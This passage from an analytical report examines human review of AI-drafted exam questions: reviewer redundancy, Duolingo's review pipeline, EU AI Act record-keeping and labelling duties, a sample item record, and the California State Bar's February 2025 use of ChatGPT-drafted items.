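**Separating those who draft from those who approve.** In the business courses that Burke describes, the instructor who wrote the prompts also approved the items. Someone in that position has already read the model's reasoning and worked on the draft, so they no longer see it fresh, and they may be reluctant to throw away an hour's work. These are sensible reasons for a separate approver, but they rest on general psychology and ordinary testing practice, not on a trial comparing the two arrangements. A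 separate approver helps little if the drafter sends them a persuasive note about why the answer key is right.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are faulty, and its reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones. The 60% figure is invented, and an organisation would have to measure its own. The reviewer finds 120 faulty drafts and misses 80. A second reviewer who also catches 60%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, finds 48 of those 80 and leaves 32.

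In reality the misses are usually related. If the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first one missed, they find only 16 more, and 64 faulty drafts remain. To see what that would mean for an exam, assume that the reviewers reject no sound drafts and that the organisation draws 200 items at random from those they approve:

| Review | Faulty drafts left | Expected faults among 200 items |
|---|---|---|
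| One reviewer | 80 | 18 |
| Two reviewers, unrelated misses | 32 | 8 |
| Two reviewers, related misses | 64 | 15 |

The pair with related misses catches fewer faults but would score higher on agreement between reviewers, a common quality measure. If each reviewer catches 60% of the 200 faulty drafts overall, the pair with related misses gives the same verdict on 168 of them (84%), while the pair with unrelated misses agrees on 104 (52%). High agreement may therefore mean only that both reviewers miss the same faults. Beck and colleagues make a similar point about data labelling, where agreement can overstate quality if everyone has seen the same machine suggestion.

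Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose that half of the 200 faults are easy, with a catch rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 30%. The average catch rate is still 60%, and the first reviewer still misses 80 faults, but 70 of them are hard ones. A second reviewer of the same ability, working alone, would leave one easy fault and 49 hard ones, for a total of 50 rather than the 32 expected if all faults were equally hard to catch. The second reviewer adds more if they have different knowledge or a different task. For example, one reviewer can answer the items without the key while the other checks every factual claim against a source.

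Both reviewers should record their verdicts before they talk, so that the more senior or confident person doesn't decide for both. How the verdicts are combined also matters. The pair with unrelated misses leaves 32 faulty drafts if one objection is enough to hold an item, but 128 if both must object, which is far more than one reviewer alone would leave. Holding items on a single objection also stops more good ones. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of the 800 sound drafts, 152 of them are held. That is acceptable when new drafts are easy to produce, as long as someone has time to look at the held items again.

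A language model costs little and doesn't tire as a second reviewer, but it may be too lenient to help much. In *STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025), one human expert and four OpenAI models rated 24 AI-written items on critical thinking. The expert was stricter than the models and pointed out cultural insensitivity and items that did not test the intended skill. One model, o3-mini, gave nearly every item the top mark. The study is small and the models are old, but a lenient second reviewer, whether human or model, finds few faults that the first one missed.

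### The Duolingo English Test

The Duolingo English Test, an online language test that universities use for admission, combines several of these arrangements. The company's own *Duolingo English Test Technical Manual* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 5,900 academic programmes accept the test, and that its developers can generate hundreds or thousands of items in a short period once they have settled the prompt.

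Software first checks the drafts for language errors, biased wording and unacceptable terms. Subject experts then check each item's facts and language and edit it if necessary. In a separate stage, two or three reviewers judge whether the item is fair to people of different backgrounds. Duolingo chooses these reviewers for their varied identities, locations and languages, and trains them to recognise content that is offensive or needs specialist knowledge. The reviewers can have an item edited or excluded. After the tests, analysts regularly look for differential item functioning.

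An internal platform, the "item factory", assigns the work and records the edits. It mixes training items into the reviewers' normal queue to monitor their consistency and give them feedback. Managers can see how long reviewers take, how many items they handle and how often they agree. Burstein, Cardwell and colleagues, who also work at Duolingo, describe the same sequence for the company's practice tests in *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment* (2025).

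Separating factual review from fairness review is a strength because the two groups of reviewers look for different faults. The feedback from training items is another, since reviewers otherwise seldom learn what they missed. But Naismith and colleagues do not report what share of faults the review catches, so their statement that it "guarantees that each item meets strict quality standards" goes beyond their evidence. The test's design limits the damage from a missed fault, because each candidate sees only a tiny part of a very large pool of items.

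In a conference report, Duolingo (2025) describes how it compared its trained reviewers' judgements of bias with a statistical analysis of test takers' results. The reviewers detected differences between men and women more easily than differences between nationalities. One writing prompt about academic preferences turned out to favour Chinese test takers, and a researcher on the project said the team would not have flagged it. A second reviewer with the same training would probably have approved it too.

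## What has to be documented and what a record can prove

Duolingo's platform stores the edits to each item and the time reviewers spend on it. An organisation that kept only a name, a date and the word "approved" could also claim to document human review, but it could prove very little if a candidate challenged an item.

### Four purposes of a record

A record of an AI-drafted item can serve four purposes:

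- tracing where the item came from, so that the organisation can find every item written by a model version that turns out to invent statutes
- showing that review took place, with names, roles and dates
- showing that review changed something, which requires the text from before the review as well as the text after it
- letting an outsider check the result, which requires the reviewers' reasons, their sources and the field-test statistics

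A reviewer's signature shows only that review took place. It doesn't identify the model or preserve the original draft, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the reviewer corrected three errors or none. It also doesn't show whether the reviewer spent twenty minutes with the statute or clicked "approve" after twenty seconds. The signature does make a named person answerable for the item, but an auditor with no other record must take that person's word for the quality of the review.

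### Records that the AI Act requires

The AI Act's record-keeping duties for deployers, like its oversight duties, apply only if the drafting system is high-risk.

According to Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner, Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. Deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law sets a different period. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. The vendor of a commercial chatbot may hold most of the logs, so test makers should find out what the vendor stores and export what they need.

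The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for exams. An item for the Multistate Bar Examination can take up to three years to go from draft to exam, so an organisation that kept its logs only for the minimum period could delete them long before any candidate saw the items. A suitable period would arguably last until the organisation has retired the item and the deadline for appeals has passed. Even a complete log is limited evidence of oversight, because it records what the machine did and not what the reviewers thought of the result.

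Article 27 requires deployers that are public bodies, or private entities providing public services, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they start using it. A ministry's exam office would have to do this assessment, and a private company that runs school leaving exams for the state probably would too, but an employer that tests its own applicants normally would not. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they could suffer, and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when the facts change.

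This duty applies even when the drafting model handles no personal data, because a badly worded item can still disadvantage blind candidates or second-language speakers.

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a separate document, a data protection impact assessment, when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. A model that writes items from a blueprint and receives no personal data does not trigger this requirement. The white paper by Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner calls the assessment voluntary in one place and required "if applicable" in another.

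The work around the model can still involve personal data. Field-test answers belong to identifiable candidates, and recording how many minutes each reviewer spent on each item is a form of staff monitoring. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, deployers that need a data protection assessment for these reasons can copy relevant sections into their fundamental rights assessment or refer to them there. The Omnibus also requires the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to develop a questionnaire template for the fundamental rights assessment.

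Public authorities that deploy a high-risk system must register their use in the EU database, and they must not use a system that its provider has not registered. The Act applies these duties only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, though Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner extend them to private entities that provide public services. The duty to register applies whether or not personal data is involved.

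It is less clear whether the people affected must be notified. Article 26(11) requires notice for high-risk systems that make decisions about people or assist in making them. A test maker can argue that a drafting tool does neither, but this is hard to maintain if the tool is high-risk under point 3(b) of Annex III, presumably because its items and keys shape people's results. An organisation that accepts high-risk status for its drafting tool should therefore plan to give notice.

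Most of these duties fall on the deployer, and an exam authority that buys its questions may not be one. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that commissions an advertisement and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, an authority that orders questions and leaves the method to its contractor would have no logs of its own and no duty to keep any. It could get the records only if its contract provided for them. The same issue arose over the California bar exam of February 2025.

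### The white paper's checklist

Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner offer deployers a 20-item checklist for before, during and after implementation. The table condenses it and adds who owes each duty.

| Stage | Entry | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Decide whether the use is high-risk, and document a "not high-risk" finding | Provider |
| Before | Written agreement with the model's supplier | Provider of the high-risk system and its supplier |
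| Before | Instructions for use | Provider supplies them |
| Before | Fundamental rights assessment, and a report of its results to the authority | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services |
| Before | Data protection assessment | Whoever controls the personal data, under the GDPR |
| Before | Relevant and representative input data | Deployer, as far as it controls the data |
| Before | Parents' consent to the use of children's data | Not an AI Act duty; depends on data protection law |
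| Before | Inform workers and consult their representatives | Deployers that are employers; the Act requires only information |
| Before | Quality management system | Provider |
| During | Follow the instructions and monitor the system | Deployer |
| During | Human supervision by competent staff with authority | Deployer |
| During | Precautions against automation bias, and the ability to override or stop the system | Provider builds them in |
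| During | Report serious incidents and risks | Deployer |
| After | Machine-readable marking of the content | Provider |
| After | Keep logs for at least six months | Deployer |
| After | Inform people about decisions that involve the system | Deployer, if the system makes or assists such decisions |

The checklist is a useful list of topics, but a test maker that treated every entry as its own legal duty would do a good deal of unnecessary work. The clearest example is the quality management system, which Article 17 requires of the provider, in proportion to the size of the provider's organisation. A test maker that only uses someone else's chatbot is not required to have one. If the test maker is itself the provider, the entries marked "Provider" also apply to it.

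The duty to inform workers is also a poor fit for drafting. It protects employees who will be subject to a high-risk system, such as software that ranks their performance, but an item writer who drafts with a chatbot is operating the system. If the organisation also uses AI to assess its reviewers' performance, that is a separate system with its own classification.

Two entries are in the wrong place, because logging has to start with the first prompt and candidates cannot act on a notice they receive after the exam. Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner themselves recommend elsewhere that organisations explain the use of AI to students and parents beforehand.

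The more serious gap is that none of the checklist's 20 entries covers whether anyone has ever overridden the system's output. The checklist does cover whether a person supervises the system, whether that person is competent and whether they can override the output. An organisation could tick every box and still have no evidence that its reviewers had changed any items.

### Marking, labelling and the exemption for reviewed text

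Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a generative system must mark its output in a machine-readable way, so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Under Article 50(4), the deployer must tell readers that a text is AI-generated if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest.

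Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner conflate these rules. They write that deployers must disclose AI-generated content to the people exposed to it, and conclude that a test maker must disclose the use of language models to those involved in the assessment. For text, the deployer's duty is much narrower. The marking duty belongs to the provider, and the Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply if their systems were already on the market. A test maker should not rely on such marks for its own records, since a mark can disappear when someone rewrites or prints a draft.

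The labelling duty probably doesn't cover exam text. The European Commission considers a text published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Drafts in an item bank clearly don't meet this definition. Exam day is less clear, because ten thousand strangers may read the same passage, but only registered candidates have access.

Purpose is the stronger ground for excluding exam passages. To be covered, a text must aim to inform the public, and an exam passage is meant to measure how well candidates read, even when it is about vaccines or elections. The guidelines are not binding and contain no exam example. Other texts from the same organisation may well be covered. For example, an exam authority that has a chatbot write a web page about changes to the admission rules is informing the public about a public service.

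Such texts are exempt if people have reviewed them or exercised editorial control over them, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing them. Human review can therefore help remove a duty here, but it cannot keep a system from being classed as high-risk.

The European Commission's definition of this review is more precise than anything in Article 14. People with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review, a cursory approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy does not count. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also be publicly identifiable.

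The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use these guidelines as their primary reference when they check compliance. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, by the law firm William Fry, concludes that organisations publishing AI-assisted content will need documented editorial workflows that name who is responsible. Deployers can also follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. The code's second section covers labelling and the cases that involve human review, according to the European Commission.

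This definition does not bind test makers when they review exam items, but it is a sensible standard to borrow. The rule about changes after sign-off is especially relevant. If an editor asks a chatbot to shorten an approved stem, the shorter version may drop the one fact that made a distractor wrong, and the reviewers will have approved only the earlier version.

### One complete item record

The following record is invented. The item is for the final exam of retail apprentices in an EU country, and it tests the rule that a consumer who buys goods online can withdraw from the contract within 14 days of receiving them.

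| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Commercial chatbot, version 3.2, used on 12 January 2027 by staff member 08 |
| Prompt | "Write a four-option question for retail apprentices on the deadline for withdrawing from an online purchase. Give the key and explain it." No example item attached |
| Raw draft | Ana orders a jacket online on 1 June and receives it on 4 June. The shop has informed her of her right to withdraw. What is the last day on which she can withdraw? A: 11 June. B: 15 June. C: 18 June. D: 4 July. Key: B, "fourteen days from the order" |
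| Reviewer 1, before seeing the key | Chose C. The period starts on delivery (Consumer Rights Directive, Article 9) |
| Reviewer 1, after seeing the key | Rejected the key. Time spent: 9 minutes |
| Reviewer 2, before seeing the key | Chose C, but noted that the deadline moves to the next working day if 18 June falls on a weekend or public holiday |
| Reviewer 2, after seeing the key | Rejected the key and asked for weekdays in the stem. Time spent: 14 minutes |
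| Edits | Key changed from B to C. Stem now reads "Tuesday 1 June" and "Friday 4 June" and rules out public holidays. Explanation rewritten, with the source |
| Approval | 3 February 2027, for field testing, by committee member 02, who neither drafted nor reviewed the item. Wording locked |
| Field test | May 2027, 412 apprentices, unscored. Difficulty 0.64, correlation with total score 0.38. Options chosen: A 6%, B 24%, C 64%, D 6% |
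| Final decision | 8 July 2027: accepted for scored use from June 2028. Check the law again before printing |

If both reviewers had approved the draft without reading it, the record would still contain two names, two dates and an approval. The raw draft would expose them, because the approved text would match it word for word, including the wrong answer key. If the organisation had kept only the final version, nobody could tell whether the model had made the mistake or someone had introduced it during editing.

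The field test would probably have caught the error, since about 264 of the 412 apprentices chose C and would have received no credit. But the statistics would have shown only that something was wrong with the item. The raw draft and the verdicts also show that the review had failed. The organisation needs to know this because the same two people may have approved hundreds of other items.

A careful reviewer may leave a draft unchanged because it is sound. In the clinical pathology study, faculty members kept 41.5% of the AI-written items as they were. For a single unchanged item, the best evidence of careful review is the answer and reason that each reviewer entered before seeing the key. Only someone who had thought about the deadline could have written Reviewer 2's note about weekends. In a large batch, the pattern of changes is also evidence. If reviewers leave 396 of 400 drafts unchanged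 and rarely give a reason, other experts should reread a sample.

The time entry can mislead an auditor. Nine minutes may mean that the reviewer looked up the directive or that the item stayed open on the screen during a phone call. A very short time is more informative, because nobody can check a legal source in fifteen seconds. Written reasons can also mislead, because a reviewer under pressure could have a chatbot write them. An auditor should be suspicious if the reasons for fifty items have the same structure and wording.

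A system that stores each verdict with an automatic time stamp, and keeps the old entry when someone corrects it, produces better evidence than a form that staff complete after a candidate has complained. A saved prompt cannot replace the raw draft, because a language model may produce different text from the same prompt, and the vendor may since have withdrawn that version of the model.

If the organisation deleted its logs after six months, the log of this draft would disappear in July 2027, eleven months before the item first counted towards anyone's result. The item record should therefore be kept separately and for longer. Because it shows how individual employees work, it can identify reviewers by number, with the list of names stored elsewhere and open to very few people.

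### What to tell test takers

If the notice duty in Article 26(11) does not apply, EU law leaves a test maker that only drafts with AI largely free to decide what it tells candidates. For the apprentices' exam, a short notice in the registration material might read:

"A language model drafted some of the questions in this exam. Two subject experts checked each of these questions, and earlier candidates tried them without being scored. No AI system marks your answers. If you think a question is faulty, you can write to us within ten days of the exam."

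Candidates learn from the notice where AI is and isn't used, how the organisation checked the questions, and how to object. The notice also commits the organisation, which should print the second sentence only if its item records support it.

Disclosing more detail creates problems for score validity and test security. If the exam marked the AI-drafted items, candidates might treat them differently, perhaps by suspecting a trick or mistake where there is none, and the scores would partly measure their attitude to AI. Publishing the prompts would let a coaching company run them on the same model and sell the results. Some of those questions could closely resemble live items, which would disadvantage candidates who could not afford the course. The complete record of a live item cannot be public because it contains the answer key.

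The records are a target for theft because they hold live items and rejected drafts, which may resemble items still in use. Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner recommend encryption and role-based access. They also advise against uploading protected material to AI tools, and recommend a written agreement that the vendor will not use the organisation's data for its own purposes, such as training its models. Without such an agreement, a test maker may expose its items during drafting, before any human review.

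The organisation can avoid much of this conflict by publishing totals instead of individual items. It could report, for example, that a model drafted 600 items, that reviewers rejected 210, changed 250 and approved 140 unchanged, and that the organisation excluded three of the approved items from scoring after the exam. These figures reveal no content and give the public some evidence that review changed the test. They can also mislead, since a high rejection rate may reflect careful reviewers or a poor model. Publishing the full records of retired items would help readers tell which, as long as no close variants are still in use.

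Live items need an outside auditor who can inspect them in confidence. The auditor, not the organisation, should choose the sample. Independent experts can then answer those items without the key and compare their verdicts with the stored ones. If they find faults in items that the original reviewers approved, the organisation learns something about how often its reviewers catch faults, which it could not have learned from its own records.

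The AI Act gives outsiders more limited access. Under Article 77, as the Omnibus amended it, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can ask the market surveillance authority for documents created or maintained under the Act. The authority can then request them from the provider or deployer. An equality body could obtain a fundamental rights assessment this way, but its access to the reviewers' verdicts on a particular item is less certain, because the Act does not expressly require anyone to write them down.

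## The California bar exam of February 2025

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, used 29 items drafted with ChatGPT in its February 2025 exam, which about 4,200 people took. The exam platform crashed repeatedly, and according to Echelman (2026), in *Audit*, candidates could at one point see other people's answers. The state legislature ordered an audit. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) gives the source, reviews and later performance of the exam's 200 multiple-choice items. The faulty items came from the drafting and review process, which was separate from the platform.

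### How ChatGPT came to draft bar exam items

For years the State Bar had bought its multiple-choice section, the Multistate Bar Examination, from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which does not allow its questions in remote exams. The State Bar expected its admissions fund to run out of money by 2026 and hoped to save on exam halls by letting candidates sit the exam at home, so it needed its own questions.

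The State Bar of California hired Kaplan, a company best known for exam preparation courses. The contract was due for approval at a meeting in May 2024, but two days before the meeting the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) wrote to Kaplan about the NCBE's copyright, and the State Bar and Kaplan did not sign until 9 August. That left six months to write and check an exam section, while the NCBE may take up to three years to develop a single question. Kaplan would have preferred to start with the July 2025 exam.

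The contract asked for roughly equal numbers of items in each of seven subjects, but did not list the topics within them. For contracts, torts and criminal law, the State Bar planned to reuse items written for its First-Year Law Students' Examination, which some law students take early in their studies. In October 2024, according to the California State Auditor, staff worked out how many items each topic needed and found that the first-year items covered negligence only in part and left out almost all of criminal procedure, including police searches and the questioning of suspects. Staff assumed that Kaplan had no time to write more.

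On 30 October, a program director emailed ACS Ventures, the State Bar's psychometric (test measurement) contractor, to ask for help producing the missing items. ACS had already done this once, after staff asked it in September to write 14 items for a November experiment. ACS had advised the State Bar to try out 49 items, but Kaplan's contract provided only 35.

According to the State Bar of California's April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, ACS wrote prompts for the topics that staff had chosen, ran them through ChatGPT, and edited the results into a standard structure. ACS did not check whether the items stated the law correctly, were biased, or suited new lawyers. Eleven of the 29 AI-drafted items in the exam came from the November experiment, so the other 18 were new.

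The State Bar had until 1 November, two days after the email, to order the NCBE's questions as a fallback. The experiment took place on 8 and 9 November, so the State Bar gave up its only alternative before it had any data on how its own questions performed.

### Who was not told

The director of the admissions office received a copy of the October email. She and the office's special counsel had talked with ACS about using AI to draft items as early as May. But nobody told the executive director, the State Bar's governing Board of Trustees, or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which is responsible for the exam's content. No written rule required staff to report such a change. According to the California State Auditor, nobody now at the State Bar can say who decided to ask ACS for the items.

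The state's Supreme Court, which must approve significant changes to the exam, did not know either. The State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits in Support of Request* reproduces its petition of 4 October 2024 asking the court to approve the new exam. The petition describes only questions from Kaplan, although staff had by then asked ACS for the 14 experimental items. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reports that the justices asked in April 2025 how and why the State Bar had used AI.

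The silence is harder to understand because the court was open to the technology. In October 2024 it had recommended that the State Bar look into new tools, including AI, that might make testing more reliable and cheaper. The court might well have approved a request to draft some questions with AI, perhaps with conditions on how to check the questions.

### One contract with AI clauses and one without

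Kaplan's contract had three clauses on AI. Kaplan had to follow the US Copyright Office's guidance on what can be copyrighted. Humans had to conceive and write every item, and AI could only improve work that a human had already created. Before delivering anything, Kaplan also had to disclose how it had used AI.

The contract with ACS had no such clauses, because the State Bar had hired ACS in December 2023 for statistical work. Staff relied on a provision covering other advice the State Bar might request. In November 2024, after both requests for items, the State Bar amended the contract to raise ACS's pay but added nothing about writing items or using AI. Kaplan would have broken its contract if it had produced the 29 items in the same way, because ChatGPT wrote the first drafts.

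Other terms in Kaplan's contract would have helped reviewers more directly. According to the State Bar of California's exhibits, Kaplan had to supply a model answer with each item and name the legal principle it tested, so that the State Bar could verify the answer key. Item writers had to keep records of their independent work and could not have access to NCBE material. ACS could hardly have given the same assurance for ChatGPT, because it did not control the model's training texts. Changing Kaplan's duties required a written amendment signed by both sides. The State Bar could have proposed an amendment asking Kaplan for the missing topics.

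These terms did not guarantee good items, since some of Kaplan's own turned out to be legally doubtful. But they would have required written disclosure of AI use before the State Bar accepted the drafts.

### The panels and the single expert

Seventeen people served on the content validation panels, which reviewed the items first. Nine worked at law schools, six were recently licensed lawyers and two were other legal experts. One of the seventeen had an inactive licence. Staff first recruited people they knew and later searched lists of new lawyers. They had no written criteria for choosing panellists, contrary to the 2014 *Standards*. The State Bar of California says in its petition that staff wanted at most seven lawyers from each category and did not advertise because they would have had to turn people away.

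ACS designed the process, trained the panellists and ran the meetings. The panels judged whether each item tested the right topic, was accurate, suited a new lawyer and was free of bias. They did not know who had written each item, so they could not look for a language model's typical mistakes. They could recommend revising or replacing an item, but could not block it.

The items then went to one subject expert, a generalist who covered all seven subjects in eight batches. The NCBE uses 14 independent experts, two for each subject. The State Bar's expert checked each item's answer key and topic, edited the item, and then decided whether his own edited version was acceptable. Kaplan's items also went back to Kaplan for revision. The State Bar describes no such step for the AI drafts, so the expert apparently had to correct them.

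### Items that skipped a check

The expert had not reviewed 33 of the 49 items in the November experiment, because the State Bar thought there was no time. The State Bar then chose the 35 best-performing items for the February exam, including 23 that he had still not reviewed. According to the California State Auditor, the State Bar left these 23 as they were to preserve their performance data.

This argument has some merit, because statistics for one wording may not apply to another, but it supports reviewing items before an experiment rather than skipping the review. The State Bar later excluded four of the 23 items from scoring, and the expert had doubts about the law in two of those four. Both had been among the best-performing items in November, which can happen even when an item's answer key is outdated.

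The State Bar had not field-tested the other 165 items. The NCBE usually tests items by including them unscored in an earlier exam. The State Bar could not do this because its exam was completely new, and its November experiment was too small to be a substitute.

Twelve days before the exam, the State Bar asked its expert to reread all 200 questions. He found that 60 needed small corrections to wording or grammar and that six more might be legally inaccurate. By then staff had printed the exam materials and uploaded the questions to the exam platform, so they made none of the changes. Some candidates later complained of typographical errors and questions with several right answers.

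The State Bar of California told the Supreme Court that a subject expert had reviewed every item before the exam. That is true only if the last reading before the exam counts as a review, because 23 items had no other expert review. That reading was of practical use only in scoring, and the expert's warnings about six doubtful items almost came too late even for that. When the State Bar told ACS about the six, ACS had already chosen 175 items to score, including four of them.

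### What the statistics showed

After the exam, ACS checked each item's difficulty and discrimination, and whether enough candidates chose the wrong options. It found performance problems in 40 of the 200 items. Of these, 23 had low or negative discrimination, 14 were too hard, 9 were too easy, and 12 had options that almost nobody chose; some had more than one problem. The table combines the auditor's figures with those in the State Bar's petition.

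| | AI-drafted (ACS) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Performance problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Possible legal inaccuracy | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Dropped from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |

The State Bar dropped 29 items in all, coincidentally the same number that ChatGPT drafted. It removed the 17 with negative discrimination, eight more to reach its target of 175, and then four legally doubtful items that ACS had meant to score. This raised the reliability of the multiple-choice section from 0.87 to 0.89, where the State Bar wanted at least 0.80.

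All six dropped AI items had negative discrimination, meaning that candidates who did better on the exam overall were less likely to choose the keyed answer. On three, a single other option was chosen more often than the key. In one criminal law item, 34% of candidates chose the key and 50% chose one other option. A wrong key, a second defensible answer or a common misunderstanding of the law could produce this pattern. The petition does not mention any later check of these keys.

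The State Bar still scored 19 of the 40 items with performance problems, including seven of the AI items, largely because it needed them to cover the subjects. It scored an AI-drafted criminal law item with a discrimination of only 0.03 but excluded a Kaplan real property item with a discrimination of 0.30, because real property had more items than it needed. The AI items were the hardest to drop because they had been ordered to fill a gap.

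Among the scored items, average discrimination was 0.18 for the AI drafts, 0.21 for Kaplan's and 0.19 for those from the first-year exam. These averages exclude the worst items from each source, which were dropped from scoring. Including them lowers the average to about 0.13 for the AI drafts and about 0.18 for each of the other two sources, based on the petition's figures.

None of the six legally doubtful items was AI-drafted. That may reassure readers who expected ChatGPT to invent law, but the finding depends on the judgement of one generalist working under time pressure.

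### How much of this was due to AI

The 45% problem rate is imprecise because it rests on only 29 AI items, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 62%. Even so, only 27 of the 171 items from other sources, or 16%, had problems. If the AI items were no worse, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The difference in the share of dropped items is much smaller (21% against 13%) and could easily be chance. The auditor also rates the State Bar's tracking data as of "undetermined reliability", so the exact counts may be slightly off.

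The figures say more about these particular drafts than about AI drafting in general. The problems were concentrated in two subjects:

| Subject | AI items with problems | Other items with problems |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and procedure | 8 of 14 | 1 of 15 |
| Torts | 4 of 7 | 7 of 21 |
| The other five subjects | 1 of 8 | 19 of 135 |

In the November experiment, the State Bar kept 11 of the 14 AI items and 24 of Kaplan's 35, so the AI drafts did at least as well as Kaplan's. The eight AI items in subjects other than criminal law and torts were probably among those 11, because the content gap was in those two subjects. Only one of the eight had a problem. Most of the weak items were ones that ACS produced in November to fill the gap and that no candidate had tried before. This suggests that the rush and the lack of a field test caused many of the flaws, though eight items is a very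 small sample.

The topics also differed, because ChatGPT had to cover criminal procedure and the first-year items left it out. Even a comparison within criminal law is therefore partly a comparison between different areas of law. Kaplan's lawyers also wrote, edited and reviewed their items several times before delivery, while ACS checked only the structure of its ChatGPT drafts. The exam can't show how those drafts would have performed if lawyers had revised them as thoroughly.

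ACS helped to create the need for extra items, drafted them, ran the panels, analysed the results and recommended which items to score. The State Bar has acknowledged that this increased the risk of a perceived conflict of interest. There is no obvious sign that ACS favoured its own work, as it found problems in its own items almost three times as often as in the others. It kept seven of its 13 problem items in the scoring, compared with 12 of 27 from the other sources. But there was no independent analyst, so candidates had to rely on ACS's own analysis.

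The California State Auditor concludes that using AI to develop questions was "not inherently problematic", which fits the evidence. The auditor criticizes the State Bar for introducing it without a structured process and without telling the people in charge.

### How well the reviewers caught faults

The panels had found issues in 17 (59%) of the 29 items that the State Bar later dropped. The expert's first review covered 25 of the 29, and he approved them all after making his revisions. In his final review, he commented on 13 of the 29. The auditor argues that the process should have identified nearly all the items with problems.

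The review panel could not reasonably be expected to catch all 29 items that were later dropped. Its members judged topic, accuracy, level and bias, and could not know how several thousand candidates would answer. Maeda and Lu's school test data show that established testing programmes also drop items after content review. Eight of the 29 items had no statistical problem, and the State Bar dropped them over legal doubts or to balance the subjects.

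The 59% also means little without the share of the 171 scored items that the panels criticised. If that share was also 59%, the panels' verdicts had no connection with whether an item was removed. If it was only 20%, the panels were quite good at picking out weak items. The auditor reports "only limited correlation" between the reviews and the removal of items, but does not give the share for scored items.

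For the expert's final review, the missing figure can be worked out. He commented on 66 of the 200 items, and 13 of those were among the 29 dropped, so the other 53 were among the 171 scored. That gives 45% against 31%, which looks like a modest ability to spot weak items. But the State Bar dropped four of the 29 precisely because he had doubted them, and these cannot count as successful predictions. A fairer comparison uses the selection that ACS made before it heard about his doubts:

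| ACS's first selection | Items | Expert had commented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be dropped | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| To be scored | 175 | 57 | 33% |

His comments were almost unrelated to the statistics. This doesn't make him a poor reviewer, since most of his comments concerned wording and grammar, which may have little effect on who answers correctly.

His record on the law is more revealing, because checking the law was his job. Of the six items he eventually doubted, two had bypassed his first review. He had approved the other four and questioned them only when he reread them in February. The published records do not establish whether the items were wrong. But his change of verdict shows that his first review was a weak safeguard, and a second lawyer might have raised the same doubts while there was still time to act.

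It is also unclear what happened to the 17 items that the panels criticised. Kaplan or the expert could have revised them before candidates saw them, so some of these failures may have occurred in repairing an item rather than in detecting its faults. Checking this would require comparing each panel comment with the draft and the final text.

### Why the pass rate nearly doubled

About 36% of candidates would have passed without the State Bar of California's adjustments, and about 65% passed with them. In its petition, the State Bar explained the adjustments as a remedy for the disruption during the exam, so the increase was not compensation for bad AI questions. In a survey after the exam, 86% of respondents reported at least one technical problem during the multiple-choice section alone.

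ACS's psychometrician recommended a passing score of 560 raw points (120 for the multiple-choice section and 440 for the written one). The Committee of Bar Examiners lowered this to 534 (114 and 420) because nobody could reliably work out how badly each candidate had been affected. It also asked the court to let ACS estimate scores for missing answers from a candidate's other answers. The State Bar of California later told candidates, in *Supreme Court Approves Expanding Provisional Licensure Program* (2025), that those who had failed would also receive an estimated score for the performance test, a practical writing task, if it was higher than their actual score.

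For the faulty items, the remedy was to leave 29 of them out of the scores.

Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025) reports that the California Supreme Court approved the exam's scoring on 2 May 2025. The court accepted that the exam had enough reliable questions, but remained concerned about how the State Bar had drafted them and the undisclosed use of AI. It ordered the State Bar to return to the NCBE's multiple-choice questions for the July exam.

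The lawsuits against Meazure Learning, which ran the exam platform, concerned the technical failures. According to Law360's *Deal Reached In California Bar Exam Class Action*, the State Bar settled its claims a month before the candidates settled theirs. Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam* reports that the company agreed to complete quality checks before it proctors future bar exams.

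### Reforms and their state in late 2026

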